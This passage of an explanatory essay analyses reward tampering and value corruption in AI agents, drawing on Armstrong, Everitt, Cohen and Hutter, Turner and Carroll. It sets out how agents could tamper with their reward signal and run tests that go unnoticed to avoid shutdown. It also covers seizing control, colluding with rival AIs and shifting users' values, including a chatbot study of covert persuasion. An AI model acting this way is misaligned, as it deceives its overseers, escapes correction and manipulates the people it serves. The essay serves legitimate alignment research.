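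This is a good argument against deliberate rigging by a machine that believes a person's preferences are fixed. It doesn't cover Armstrong's machine, which knows exactly how its actions affect the answers but has a faulty theory of what the answers mean. Armstrong also replied that most proposals for value learning break the condition that the machine's actions don't affect preferences. For the film assistant, a model in which its recommendations affect the viewer's taste would be accurate.

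Shah and Armstrong turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Armstrong added a note that he had misunderstood Shah's point. Shah agreed that any behaviour can be represented as maximising a complicated enough reward function, and that a bad prior or update rule would cause problems. He maintained only that in an assistance game these problems aren't rigging and should have another name.

Naming the failure correctly helps designers decide what to repair. If an actor is exploiting a separate estimator, designers can have the system plan with the two together. That won't help if a unified system has concluded that people like heroin once someone has forced it on them.

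Designers also can't just ban reward functions that depend on what a person says. Armstrong gives the example of a medical system that has identified an operation that would help a patient but may perform it only with consent. Its reward depends on the patient's answer, so it has an incentive to persuade the patient, and most people would want it to try. It is hard to define which means of persuasion are acceptable and what counts as genuine consent. Even hunger creates a similar dependence, since people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full.

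### Bridging assumptions

Armstrong concluded that designers gain little by giving a machine a prior over human preferences unless they also say how to update it. He calls the missing part bridging assumptions, which connect what a person does to what the person wants.

Suppose someone orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it, recommends it to friends and comes back for more. This is evidence that they like it. But if the restaurant's owner is their boss, their probation officer, or a mobster to whom they owe money and who sometimes does the cooking, their behavior is only weak evidence. If the owner is their child or their lover, the evidence is weaker for different reasons and to a different extent. The machine can't learn from the orders alone how to interpret them.

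A common bridging assumption is that people know their own reward function and act on it rationally, or rationally with some random error. Armstrong thinks that under this assumption, drugging a person can be an optimal policy rather than a mistake in pursuing one. Brain surgery can also be optimal if the assumption doesn't specify who counts as the person. He would instead want a joint prior, which assigns a probability to each combination of a reward function and a way of behaving. It would have to describe people's biases as well as what they might want.

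It would also have to contain judgements about influence. Armstrong imagines a person who feels sick at the sight of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. He doesn't mind if a machine mildly argues the person into trying some, but he would object if it did the same with heroin or prevented the person's tastes from ever changing. To a sufficiently powerful machine, arguing and forcing may be nearly the same thing, so people have to supply the distinction.

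Bridging assumptions therefore play the same role in value learning as the intended conditions play in reward function tampering. In the gridworld, the designers have to say that the agent may not walk around the user. In the heroin case, the designers have to say that a "yes" doesn't count if the machine drugged the person to get it. A causal diagram can show where such a judgement is necessary, but not what it should be. The gridworld's designers could state their judgement in a sentence, whereas Armstrong's would amount to a theory of human psychology and of acceptable persuasion.

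### Two ways to take a variable out of reach

Every remedy that Everitt and colleagues examine, except rewarding whole histories, uses at least one of two methods to keep a sensitive variable off the paths by which an agent can increase its reward.

One method is to judge the future by the current version of the variable. The agent can't change that version because it is already in place when the agent acts. Current-reward-function optimisation does this with the reward function, and belief-based rewards do it with the predictive model that turns observations into beliefs.

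The other method makes the reward depend on a hidden variable that the agent's actions never affect. Direct and counterfactual learning both do this with the reward function.

The methods have different drawbacks. An agent that uses the current version of a variable may be inconsistent over time. A hidden variable can stay the same, so the agent can plan to learn about it. But designers find hidden variables harder to specify, and the agent needs more computation to optimise for them.

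### Protecting the learning rule

A learner with a hidden variable still needs the other method, because its learning rule is a program that it might rewrite. Suppose the agent judges a future by the learning process $\rho_n$ that it will have at the end. It then maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho_n)\,R(h_n),$$

and it can increase this by installing a rule that always selects a generous reward function. The memory that stores the rule has become another parameter tile. Considered as a whole, the process is now "whatever the rule in memory says", which is riggable even if the rule that the designers installed was not.

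Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent at step $k$ apply its present rule to the evidence it predicts:

$$\sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho_k)\,R(h_n).$$

Suppose the agent in the gridworld doesn't yet know whether to gather rocks or diamonds, and the user will tell it to gather diamonds. It could replace its learning rule with one that values both at $+1$ whatever the user says. By the new rule, a goal area with one rock and one diamond would earn 2 per step. With the present rule, the agent would learn from the user that rocks count as $-1$. By that rule, the same area would earn 0 and a diamond alone would earn 1, so the agent has nothing to gain from the replacement.

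This is a milder form of current-reward-function optimisation. The agent holds its method of learning fixed, but not the conclusions it has reached so far, so it can still have a reason to visit the user.

### The combined agent

If the agent uses the present rule, its designers must again choose between the TI-considering and TI-ignoring variants of current-reward-function optimisation, this time for changes to the rule. A TI-considering agent would have a reason to stop the designers from repairing a rule that misreads the user, so Everitt and colleagues propose a combined agent that is TI-ignoring about such changes.

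This agent could still stick pictures on its lens, so Everitt and colleagues also combine TI-ignoring optimisation with belief-based rewards. The agent then uses its current reward function to score the beliefs that its current predictive model would form. It gains nothing from making its reward function more generous or from sticking a picture on its lens, provided that the conditions each remedy needs by itself are met.

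In the equations for this combination, the agent's actions can affect the camera and the predictive model but not the reward function. This omission makes no difference for a TI-ignoring agent, because its plans don't depend on later reward functions. To also combine belief-based rewards with direct learning, the designers would have to restate the intended task in terms of the agent's beliefs.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that under reasonable assumptions, reward tampering is not an instrumental goal for agents that combine these principles. They argue this from diagrams and name practical algorithms and experiments as the next step. They also assume that the intended task is fixed and leave open how to specify a good reward function.

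The film assistant needs the same kind of remedy, but its designers have less information to build it from. The assistant can judge future evenings by the viewer's present taste only if it can query a copy of that taste, such as a model trained on her past choices. That copy goes out of date when her taste changes for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and a new copy would include any changes the thrillers have caused.

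## The argument that evidence about goals is always ambiguous

A causal influence diagram marks the variable that the agent maximises, but an agent that has to learn its goal from experience isn't told which variable that is. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that this can lead the agent to tamper with its reward. Suppose people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. The paper also discusses an analogous failure in assistance games. If its argument is right, tampering and corrupted value learning could share a cause that doesn't depend on anyone drawing the right diagram.

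### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. Real designers might also choose a bad measure, but the box's number is assumed to be correct, so the only thing that can go wrong is how it gets to the agent.

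The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The reward may equal the number on the box (the world hypothesis) or the number the camera sees (the signal hypothesis). Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every past reward equally well. More experience of the same kind won't distinguish them, because both will fit that equally well too.

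An agent can test whether its reward tracks the state of the world or the number its camera sees. In an article that The Decoder republished in 2022, Cohen and Hutter describe a test in which the agent holds a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward will always match the paper, because the number reaches the agent through the camera. The test can therefore refute the world hypothesis, which the designers hoped the agent would hold, but never the camera hypothesis.

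One of the interviewers asked where the reward was really coming from. Cohen answered that both hypotheses are equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel. The designers had the box in mind, but the data don't show this.

Everitt and colleagues would call the sheet of paper input tampering, like the picture of a diamond on the lens. But their agent already had a reward function that scored images, while this agent is still trying to find out what its reward depends on.

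### Why an unlikely hypothesis is worth testing

Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by improving the world, and gives the signal hypothesis a probability of $q$. The test takes one step. To keep the case for testing weak, count that step's reward as zero. If the signal hypothesis turns out to be true, the agent can show the camera a 1 at every remaining step. Otherwise it goes back to work. With $n$ steps left, testing is worth

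$$(n-1)\left[q \times 1 + (1-q)\times 0.6\right] = (n-1)(0.6 + 0.4q),$$

and never testing is worth $0.6n$. The test pays when

$$q > \frac{1.5}{n-1}.$$

An agent that gives the signal hypothesis a 10% chance should test it if it has at least 17 steps left. With a million steps left, a probability of about 1.5 in a million is enough.

If the agent couldn't run a test, it would need much more confidence. If the box would drop to 0 once the agent stopped working, covering the camera for good would be worthwhile only if $q$ were above 60%. Ring and Orseau's threshold for using the delusion box was high for a similar reason, since their calculation didn't include a reversible trial that would lose the agent little.

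### Four assumptions that lead to tampering

Cohen lists six assumptions in the interview. Four of them lead to tampering, and the other two turn it into a catastrophe.

The agent first has to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen accepts that training may produce a policy that does narrow tasks without any such hypotheses, but he thinks some difficult and valuable tasks require them. His example is an agent that gets 50 plays at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to guess early on what earns points, check its guesses, and use the remaining plays to score. His claim seems right for a general-purpose agent, though less so for a system that developers retrain for every job.

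The argument also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes understanding the value of information. The best objection is an agent Cohen designed himself, which doesn't plan this way. It considers many plausible models of the world, judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. In the example above, its worst case is $0.6(n-1)$ if it tests and $0.6n$ if it doesn't, so it never tests, however long it has left. Cohen replies that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce rational planners unless someone makes a special effort to avoid it. The assumption is therefore a prediction about what developers will do, and they could make it false.

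The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, that the agent doesn't dismiss the signal hypothesis from the start. Cohen thinks a chess program would dismiss it, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is far simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games. But an agent that works in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the signal hypothesis adds little complexity.

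Suppose the agent halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Twenty extra bits then make the signal hypothesis about a million times less likely, just enough to stop the agent with a million steps left from testing it. A chess program would need far more than twenty bits to describe the planet and the computer from scratch. An agent with a detailed model of its surroundings might need fewer, because it only has to point to a different part of that model.

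One of the interviewers suggested that designers could teach the agent which hypothesis they mean by covering the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that if the designers did this by pressing a button, the signal hypothesis would become "the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which would fit the data again. He agreed that such moves might make the signal hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considered it, and said he would like people to try. The agent's prior can therefore decide between the hypotheses when the data can't, and designers have some influence over that prior.

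Finally, the agent must have little to lose by testing. A short-sighted agent can have too much to lose. With five steps left, the agent in the example would test only if $q$ were above 37.5%. A far-sighted agent may also have too much to lose if people are watching. Suppose there is a probability $s$ that someone sees the sheet of paper and shuts the agent down. Over a long future, testing is worthwhile only if $(1-s)(0.6+0.4q) > 0.6$. For an agent that gives the signal hypothesis a 10% chance, $s$ has to be below 6.25%. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that sacrifices little, and an experiment that nobody notices would avoid the risk of shutdown.

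### Two more that lead to catastrophe

The remaining assumptions are that the agent's actions give it some way of taking over the world, and that it would beat less capable opponents who tried to stop it. An interviewer asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't just seal itself in and show the camera pieces of paper. He replied that people would turn it off, and even if they didn't, a comet might hit the camera. An agent that only maximises expected reward will use any amount of energy to cut its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million.

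The other interviewer asked whether the ambiguity mattered if an agent would fend off interference either way. Cohen said an agent convinced of the world hypothesis might also seek power, but would use it to raise the number on the box, which is good by definition. If the reward came from a person's reported satisfaction, such an agent might not take over, because the person might object.

Designers might prevent a takeover by shutting the agent and its operator in an isolated room and making the agent care only about rewards it gets before the operator leaves. Cohen thinks such a room is probably feasible, but concedes that the agent could still manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers, which he calls bad but not a disaster. The room would therefore prevent a takeover but not feedback tampering.

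Rival AI systems might also keep the agent in check. Cohen expects them to accept a deal instead, since each would intervene in its own reward if it could, and the most capable one could offer to secure maximum reward for them all. This argument works only if the rivals have the same flaw, because a rival that only imitated human behaviour would have no reward to secure.

### From rewards to human behaviour

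Cohen said on the podcast Hear This Idea that inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. The machine observes a person's actions and infers their purpose. One hypothesis is that the person was trying to bring about things they want. But the actions also reliably caused records of human-like actions to enter the machine. If the machine infers that this was their purpose, it will take control of the recording equipment to make sure such records keep arriving. Cohen thinks a machine is somewhat more likely to dismiss this hypothesis from the start than the hypothesis that reward tracks the camera. That is plausible, since people seldom act in order to be recorded.

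The paper's claim applies only to "approximate solutions to assistance games". An exact solution starts from a full statement of the game, including a prior over the person's reward functions and a model of how the person would act under each. If that statement doesn't include the hypothesis about the records, no evidence can lead the machine to adopt it. But researchers generally consider the exact calculation intractable, as *AssistanceZero* (2025) explains, so practical systems have to approximate.

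The argument doesn't apply to every approximation. A machine that approximates its calculations but uses a fixed model of what the person's actions mean isn't uncertain about their meaning. It may make mistakes, but it has no reason to run the experiment. The ambiguity returns only if the machine has to learn for itself what the actions are evidence of.

### A common cause for some agents

The film assistant's evidence passes through several stages: the viewer's taste before the assistant arrived, her taste now, the ratings she gives, and the file that records them. The assistant could suppose that its goal depends on any one of these. As long as her taste holds steady and the file is accurate, all four hypotheses fit the evidence.

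If the assistant edits the file and its reward goes up, the result rules out every version except the one about the file. If it instead gives her a taste for thrillers and she rates them highly, the result rules out the version about her original taste but not the other three. The same reasoning can therefore lead to tampering or to a changed taste, depending on where the assistant intervenes.

However, both failures can occur without this ambiguity. The child who knows that the mother will answer "banker" has no doubt about what the answer means, because its learning rule is to adopt it. An agent programmed to maximise its observed reward has no doubt either. And a direct learner with an accurate, fixed model of the evidence sees the same data without gaining a reason to tamper. The argument identifies a common cause of the two failures in agents that have to work out what their feedback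 refers to while they act on it, but in other agents it shows only that the failures are similar.

Even when both failures have the same cause, one remedy may not work equally well on both. A pessimistic film assistant would leave the ratings file alone, because some plausible model would always predict a bad outcome from editing it. It might also be slow to start recommending thrillers. But mentors ordinarily recommend thrillers. Once the assistant had seen a mentor's recommendations change viewers' tastes with no drop in ratings, its worst-case model would no longer predict a bad outcome from recommending them.

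### Whether training produces an agent that wants reward

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning usually doesn't produce such an agent. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

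Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that success, such as spotting trash and grabbing it. Later the robot learns enough to realise it could press the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but Turner asks why it would want that, since training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button. The robot might even avoid the button, because a robot that spends its time pressing buttons doesn't put trash away. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function for much the same reason.

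According to some theorems, reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that their conditions don't hold in the real world. An algorithm that met them would eventually send you to the other side of the world to take cocaine, if the cocaine were rewarding enough. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and an AI that tried every action once would quickly destroy itself.

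He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects for reaching red objects.

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient training, which includes REINFORCE and PPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models. These methods adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. He had already made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill you and then wirehead forever, but he doesn't think real training leads to anything like it. Cohen and colleagues analyse an agent that plans in an unknown environment, so the two works are partly about different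 kinds of agent.

### Replies to Turner

When the interviewers put this objection to Cohen, he suggested dropping the word "reward". An agent that plays one unfamiliar game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. The agent can interfere with that observation, whatever we call it. Policy-gradient training could produce an agent like this if the games kept changing and the network could see its past scores. Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to get reward.

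Turner points out that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, yet most people don't pursue it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a change only in real lives, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. By contrast, a learning algorithm with a model of the world can train on situations that haven't happened yet. This is a fair point about model-based training, but Turner had said in a note that the essay doesn't cover it.

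Paul Christiano, commenting on Turner's essay, argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever should bring reward will tend to earn more than a policy of trying to do the task, so he expects training to select the reward-seeking policy over time. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent may come to want the finished task first, and then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if maximizing reward differs from doing the task only in rare situations, such as when the agent seizes control of the reward. He thought it less likely if the two always differ slightly, as when an agent can nearly always earn a little more reward by working out what its human raters will like. Finnveden's distinction seems the most useful here, because developers could measure how often reward and task differ in training.

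An agent may also want something other than the task or the reward. *Reward button alignment* notes that a button press is conspicuous and comes immediately before the reward, so an agent could easily learn to want the press. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes systems that want to influence what developers deploy, even if they have to give up reward to do it. According to *Reward Function Design*, agents that plan ahead often judge their plans by a learned estimate of value, which can differ from the true reward in new situations. Some planners may therefore not aim at the actual reward either.

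### The premise at issue, and value learners

Turner disputes that the agent treats its reward as evidence about what to pursue, a premise that comes before all six of Cohen's assumptions. Cohen fits this objection into his own scheme as a failure of the third assumption, treating a robot that just wants the trash put away as one with an overwhelming bias towards the world hypothesis. But a merely biased agent would change its mind if it happened to see the result of the test, while Turner's robot would go on collecting trash because it was never asking what its reward referred to.

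Cohen thinks an agent that fixes on one goal in this way will be less capable. If the star that earned points was always on the right and is now on the left, a good agent should try one direction and learn from the result. He admits that in some experiments of this kind the agent probably no longer sees any reward, so it can't learn. A deployed system that receives no further feedback can't learn this way either, so it couldn't use the experiment with the sheet of paper to find the answer.

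Turner's objection doesn't apply to a value learner that designers explicitly programmed to infer a reward function and plan with it. Like AIXI, such a learner pursues its objective because designers programmed it to. The objection does apply if developers first fit a model of what people want and then train a policy on that model's scores, because the policy may never learn to treat high scores as a goal.

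Even then, the policy can corrupt its feedback. The approval-trained agents in REALab moved blocks they happened to come across, which they could do without wanting reward for its own sake. A film assistant trained on ratings could likewise change its viewer's taste without aiming to.

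## When the person's own values can be changed

Direct learning assumes that the agent can't change the intended reward function, so its diagram has no arrow from the agent's actions to $\Theta_*$. An accurate diagram for the film assistant would include that arrow, because a viewer's taste depends partly on what she watches.

Her taste also produces the evidence that guides the assistant, so a single node for it would now create a loop. The diagram needs a separate taste node for each step, which adds the path $A_1 \to \Theta_{*,2} \to R_2$. This path has the same shape as the one an agent uses when it steps on a parameter tile.

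Bayes' rule doesn't close the path. An agent can't plan to move its own beliefs in a chosen direction, but it can plan to move the fact that those beliefs are about. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that its viewer prefers silent films, which it can find on one evening in five, and gives a 10% chance to thrillers, which it can always find. If it leaves her taste alone, it expects a good match on

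$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 28\%$$

of evenings. If a month of thrillers would raise the chance that she prefers them to 80%, it expects a good match on 84% of the evenings after that. The assistant could have an accurate model of her throughout and still gain by changing her.

Experimental evidence suggests that a machine can change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue for leniency on acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts they had rated below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to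 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed for acts discussed with a neutral chatbot.

The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Because participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, the researchers also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but this evidence is indirect at best. The chatbot was instructed to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show that a system trained on feedback would learn to do the same.

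### Reward functions that change with the person

Micah Carroll and colleagues model this situation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\} \rangle.$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a cognitive state of the person, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her evaluations. Her reward function in cognitive state $\theta$ is $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ lets an action change the person as well as the world.

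Each $R_\theta$ can score any step, including steps where the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent what someone thinks now about how a system should treat her after she changes.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The two versions of Bob evaluate the actions as follows:

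| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, natural Bob would give a total of 100 to a system that always did nothing and −1,000 to one that always showed him conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob would give them −1,000 and 1,000. No policy is best under both reward functions, so Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous.

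The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if he judges each step by the values he has at the time, even though this rule might seem fair. Influencing him loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800, while doing nothing gains only 100. Even over three steps, influencing him gives a higher total, 100 against 30.

This calculation adds ratings from two versions of Bob, who may not use the same scale. If natural Bob had rated the conspiracy theories at −1,000, the system would have left him alone for those ten steps. But influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings to outweigh natural Bob's, and neither version has a reason to stop making his ratings more extreme.

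### Which evaluation should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows weaknesses that Bob's case does not. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. The system can push him into poetry or do nothing.

| Objective | How it evaluates each step | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek, starting with his ambition |
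|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's values at that step | Shows conspiracy theories | Does nothing |
| Final | By the person's values at the end | Shows conspiracy theories | Pushes him until the last step |
| Initial | By the person's values at the start | Does nothing | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts | By the values the person would have had without the system | Does nothing | Pushes him |
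| Constrained real-time | By values at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Myopic | By present values, looking one step ahead | Does nothing | Pushes him |
| Privileged | By one set of values that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | By every set of values the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |

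The final objective gives the system the most freedom to influence people. Even with a single step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns 100, while leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people rate a response after reading it. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time are closer to the real-time objective.

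The initial objective applies current-reward-function optimisation to a person. It protects Bob only because he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he then happens to return to his natural state, it changes him back. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because influenced Bob will ask to stay as he is.

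Derek's case shows that a system pursuing this objective can also change the values that the objective uses. The system gains nothing from the change itself, which happens because achieving Derek's ambition makes him hate it. He then loses 10 at every step, as measured by his new values.

The natural shifts objective resembles counterfactual learning with a safe policy of doing nothing. It lets Bob's values develop, but it works just as badly for Derek because he would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone. It also rules out improving a person's values beyond what would have happened anyway, which may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

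Under the constrained real-time and ParetoUD objectives, the system does nothing and so harms neither man. ParetoUD can permit influence if every possible version of the person would accept it. But natural Bob's total falls by 110 each time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, so only a system that never shows him one meets this condition.

Making the system short-sighted isn't a general solution either. *MONA* uses the path criterion to prove that its short-sighted agent has no incentive to control later states, but some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. YouTube successfully tested a longer horizon to reduce clickbait, but a longer horizon also gives a system time to benefit from slower kinds of influence. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, influence is the best plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

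### Cutting a path out of the objective

Designers may be able to avoid ranking a person's possible values if the system has no reason to influence those values. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method for "delicate" parts of the world, which are both subtle (it is hard to specify a reward for them) and manipulable (deliberate action can easily cause harm through them). Political beliefs may be delicate because it seems wrong for designers to rank them. An implemented reward function may be delicate because the agent could rewrite any rule against changing it.

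The designers divide the state of the world into a delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$. The agent's actions can raise its reward through either part, and the method keeps only the path through $S$:

1. The designers choose a default action $\bar{a}$.
2. They predict how the delicate part would develop if the agent took that action, and call the result $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$.
3. For each action $a$ that the agent is considering, they simulate a future in which $a$ affects the robust part as usual but the delicate part develops as $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$.
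4. The agent takes the action with the highest total reward in these simulations.

In the notation of nested counterfactuals, the agent maximises

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\,a},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy it expects to follow later. The action under consideration can't change $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate part.

The simulated future couldn't happen in reality, because the action would affect both parts. Experiments therefore can't measure the quantity beyond a single step, so the designers need a good simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest approximating $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$ by predicting the delicate part under a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how it usually changes, or freezing it at its present value.

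In the first test of the idea, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge the person into a river. A standard agent does this. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and freeze it, barging no longer opens the short path in the simulation, so the agent takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, including a random mistake by the agent, the agent takes the short path.

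The designers could instead penalise the agent for its effect on a person. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that this gives a recommender a reason to stop its users from developing new interests, because new interests would count as an effect. They contrast such penalties with path-specific objectives, under which the agent doesn't try to influence people but doesn't try to avoid influencing them either.

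### A recommender that still changes its users

The second experiment used a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate, but not how often they visit, because they think it is fair for a system to earn loyalty through good service.

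Across 100 runs, all three approximations slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. The default policy worked slightly better than the other two. But users' interests still changed. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some change, and an accurate one causes more because it repeatedly shows people the same topics.

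The method therefore also needs the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives use as a mallet. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for an isolated reward function, and perhaps for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions, but nobody has a general way to prove it. The experiment by Teng and colleagues doesn't show whether moral values are stable in this sense, because their chatbot was trying to change people's minds.

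### Influence as an aim and as a side effect

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. The agent intended it if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. In their example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he could get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

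The test separates two film assistant cases that look the same from outside. In both, the assistant must choose between showing thrillers and silent films in January, and a month of thrillers will turn the viewer into a thriller fan.

In the first case, she dislikes thrillers at first. Showing her thrillers earns the assistant 2 in January and turns her into a thriller fan, which earns it 10 in February. Showing her silent films earns it 5 in January and leaves her taste unchanged, so it earns another 5 in February. In the second case, she is happy to watch thrillers from the start. Thrillers earn the assistant 8 in January and silent films earn it 5, but in February it earns 5 whatever her taste is by then.

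| Case and January films | Actual total | Total if she becomes a thriller fan either way | Total if her taste stays the same either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, thrillers | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| First case, silent films | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Second case, thrillers | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Second case, silent films | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In both cases, the assistant shows thrillers and her taste changes. In the first, it would prefer to show silent films if she were certain to acquire the new taste whatever it showed, so it shows thrillers in order to change her taste. In the second, it would still show thrillers under that condition, so the change is a side effect.

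The last column gives the totals that a path-specific objective would use if the designers froze her taste. In the first case, the assistant switches to silent films. In the second, it keeps showing thrillers, and she still becomes a thriller fan.

The designers can't tell from a causal diagram which case they have. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove that intention, as they define it, has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, so a path in the diagram shows only that intention is possible.

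They also propose a version of the test that requires only observing behaviour. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system does something else. One game-playing agent had trained on levels with a coin at the far end. When experimenters put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin hadn't been a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

The test can mislead when the guarantee also changes something else. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence also named the explosive, which may be why the model refused, so we can't conclude from the refusal that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives. Testing the film assistant this way would require a simulated viewer, since nobody can guarantee a real viewer's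 taste.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately ignore the distinction between aims and side effects. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's values develop differently than they would under inaction, which includes both of the viewer's cases. They chose this broader definition because many real settings don't seem stable, so harmless intentions aren't much protection. This is a good reason to measure changes in taste directly, but designers still need the narrower definition to know whether a path-specific objective would help.

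### The argument that the standard itself moves

There is a serious argument that changing a person's values is a different failure from tampering. When an agent rewrites its scoring program, the intended reward function doesn't change, so the designers can still use it to judge the agent's behavior. But when a system changes a person's values, it changes the standard itself, and someone has to decide whether the person's old or new values should count.

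Carroll and colleagues support this with a second story that has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she rates at −100, or leave her alone, which she rates at 10. Once she has energy, she rates nudging at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, although others would find the nudge paternalistic. A rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and rewards must treat Bob and Diana alike, so if the right answers differ, the designers need other information to distinguish the two cases.

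On the opposing view, changing a person's values and tampering with a reward function involve the same causal path, with a different variable on it. Farquhar and colleagues treat both a reward function and a person's preferences as delicate state, and show that several earlier remedies are versions of their method. Current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function fixed, just as training a recommender on a frozen model of its user's taste holds her preferences fixed. Counterfactual learning predicts what would have happened under a default policy. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy as the default and draws a separate action from it.

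Armstrong's example of the inspector and the button shows that identifying tampering also requires an outside judgement, so this need is not limited to cases where a person's values can change. Farquhar and colleagues concede that deciding what counts as "delicate" is a complicated ethical choice.

However, the two judgements differ in kind. A rewritten scoring program may award full marks, but nobody has to respect its score as they would a person's opinion. Influenced Bob is still Bob, and he may sincerely object to anyone changing him back. The designers of a vacuum cleaner can check what they meant it to do. When a system can change Bob's values, its designers also have to decide whose wishes have authority, and they may reasonably disagree.

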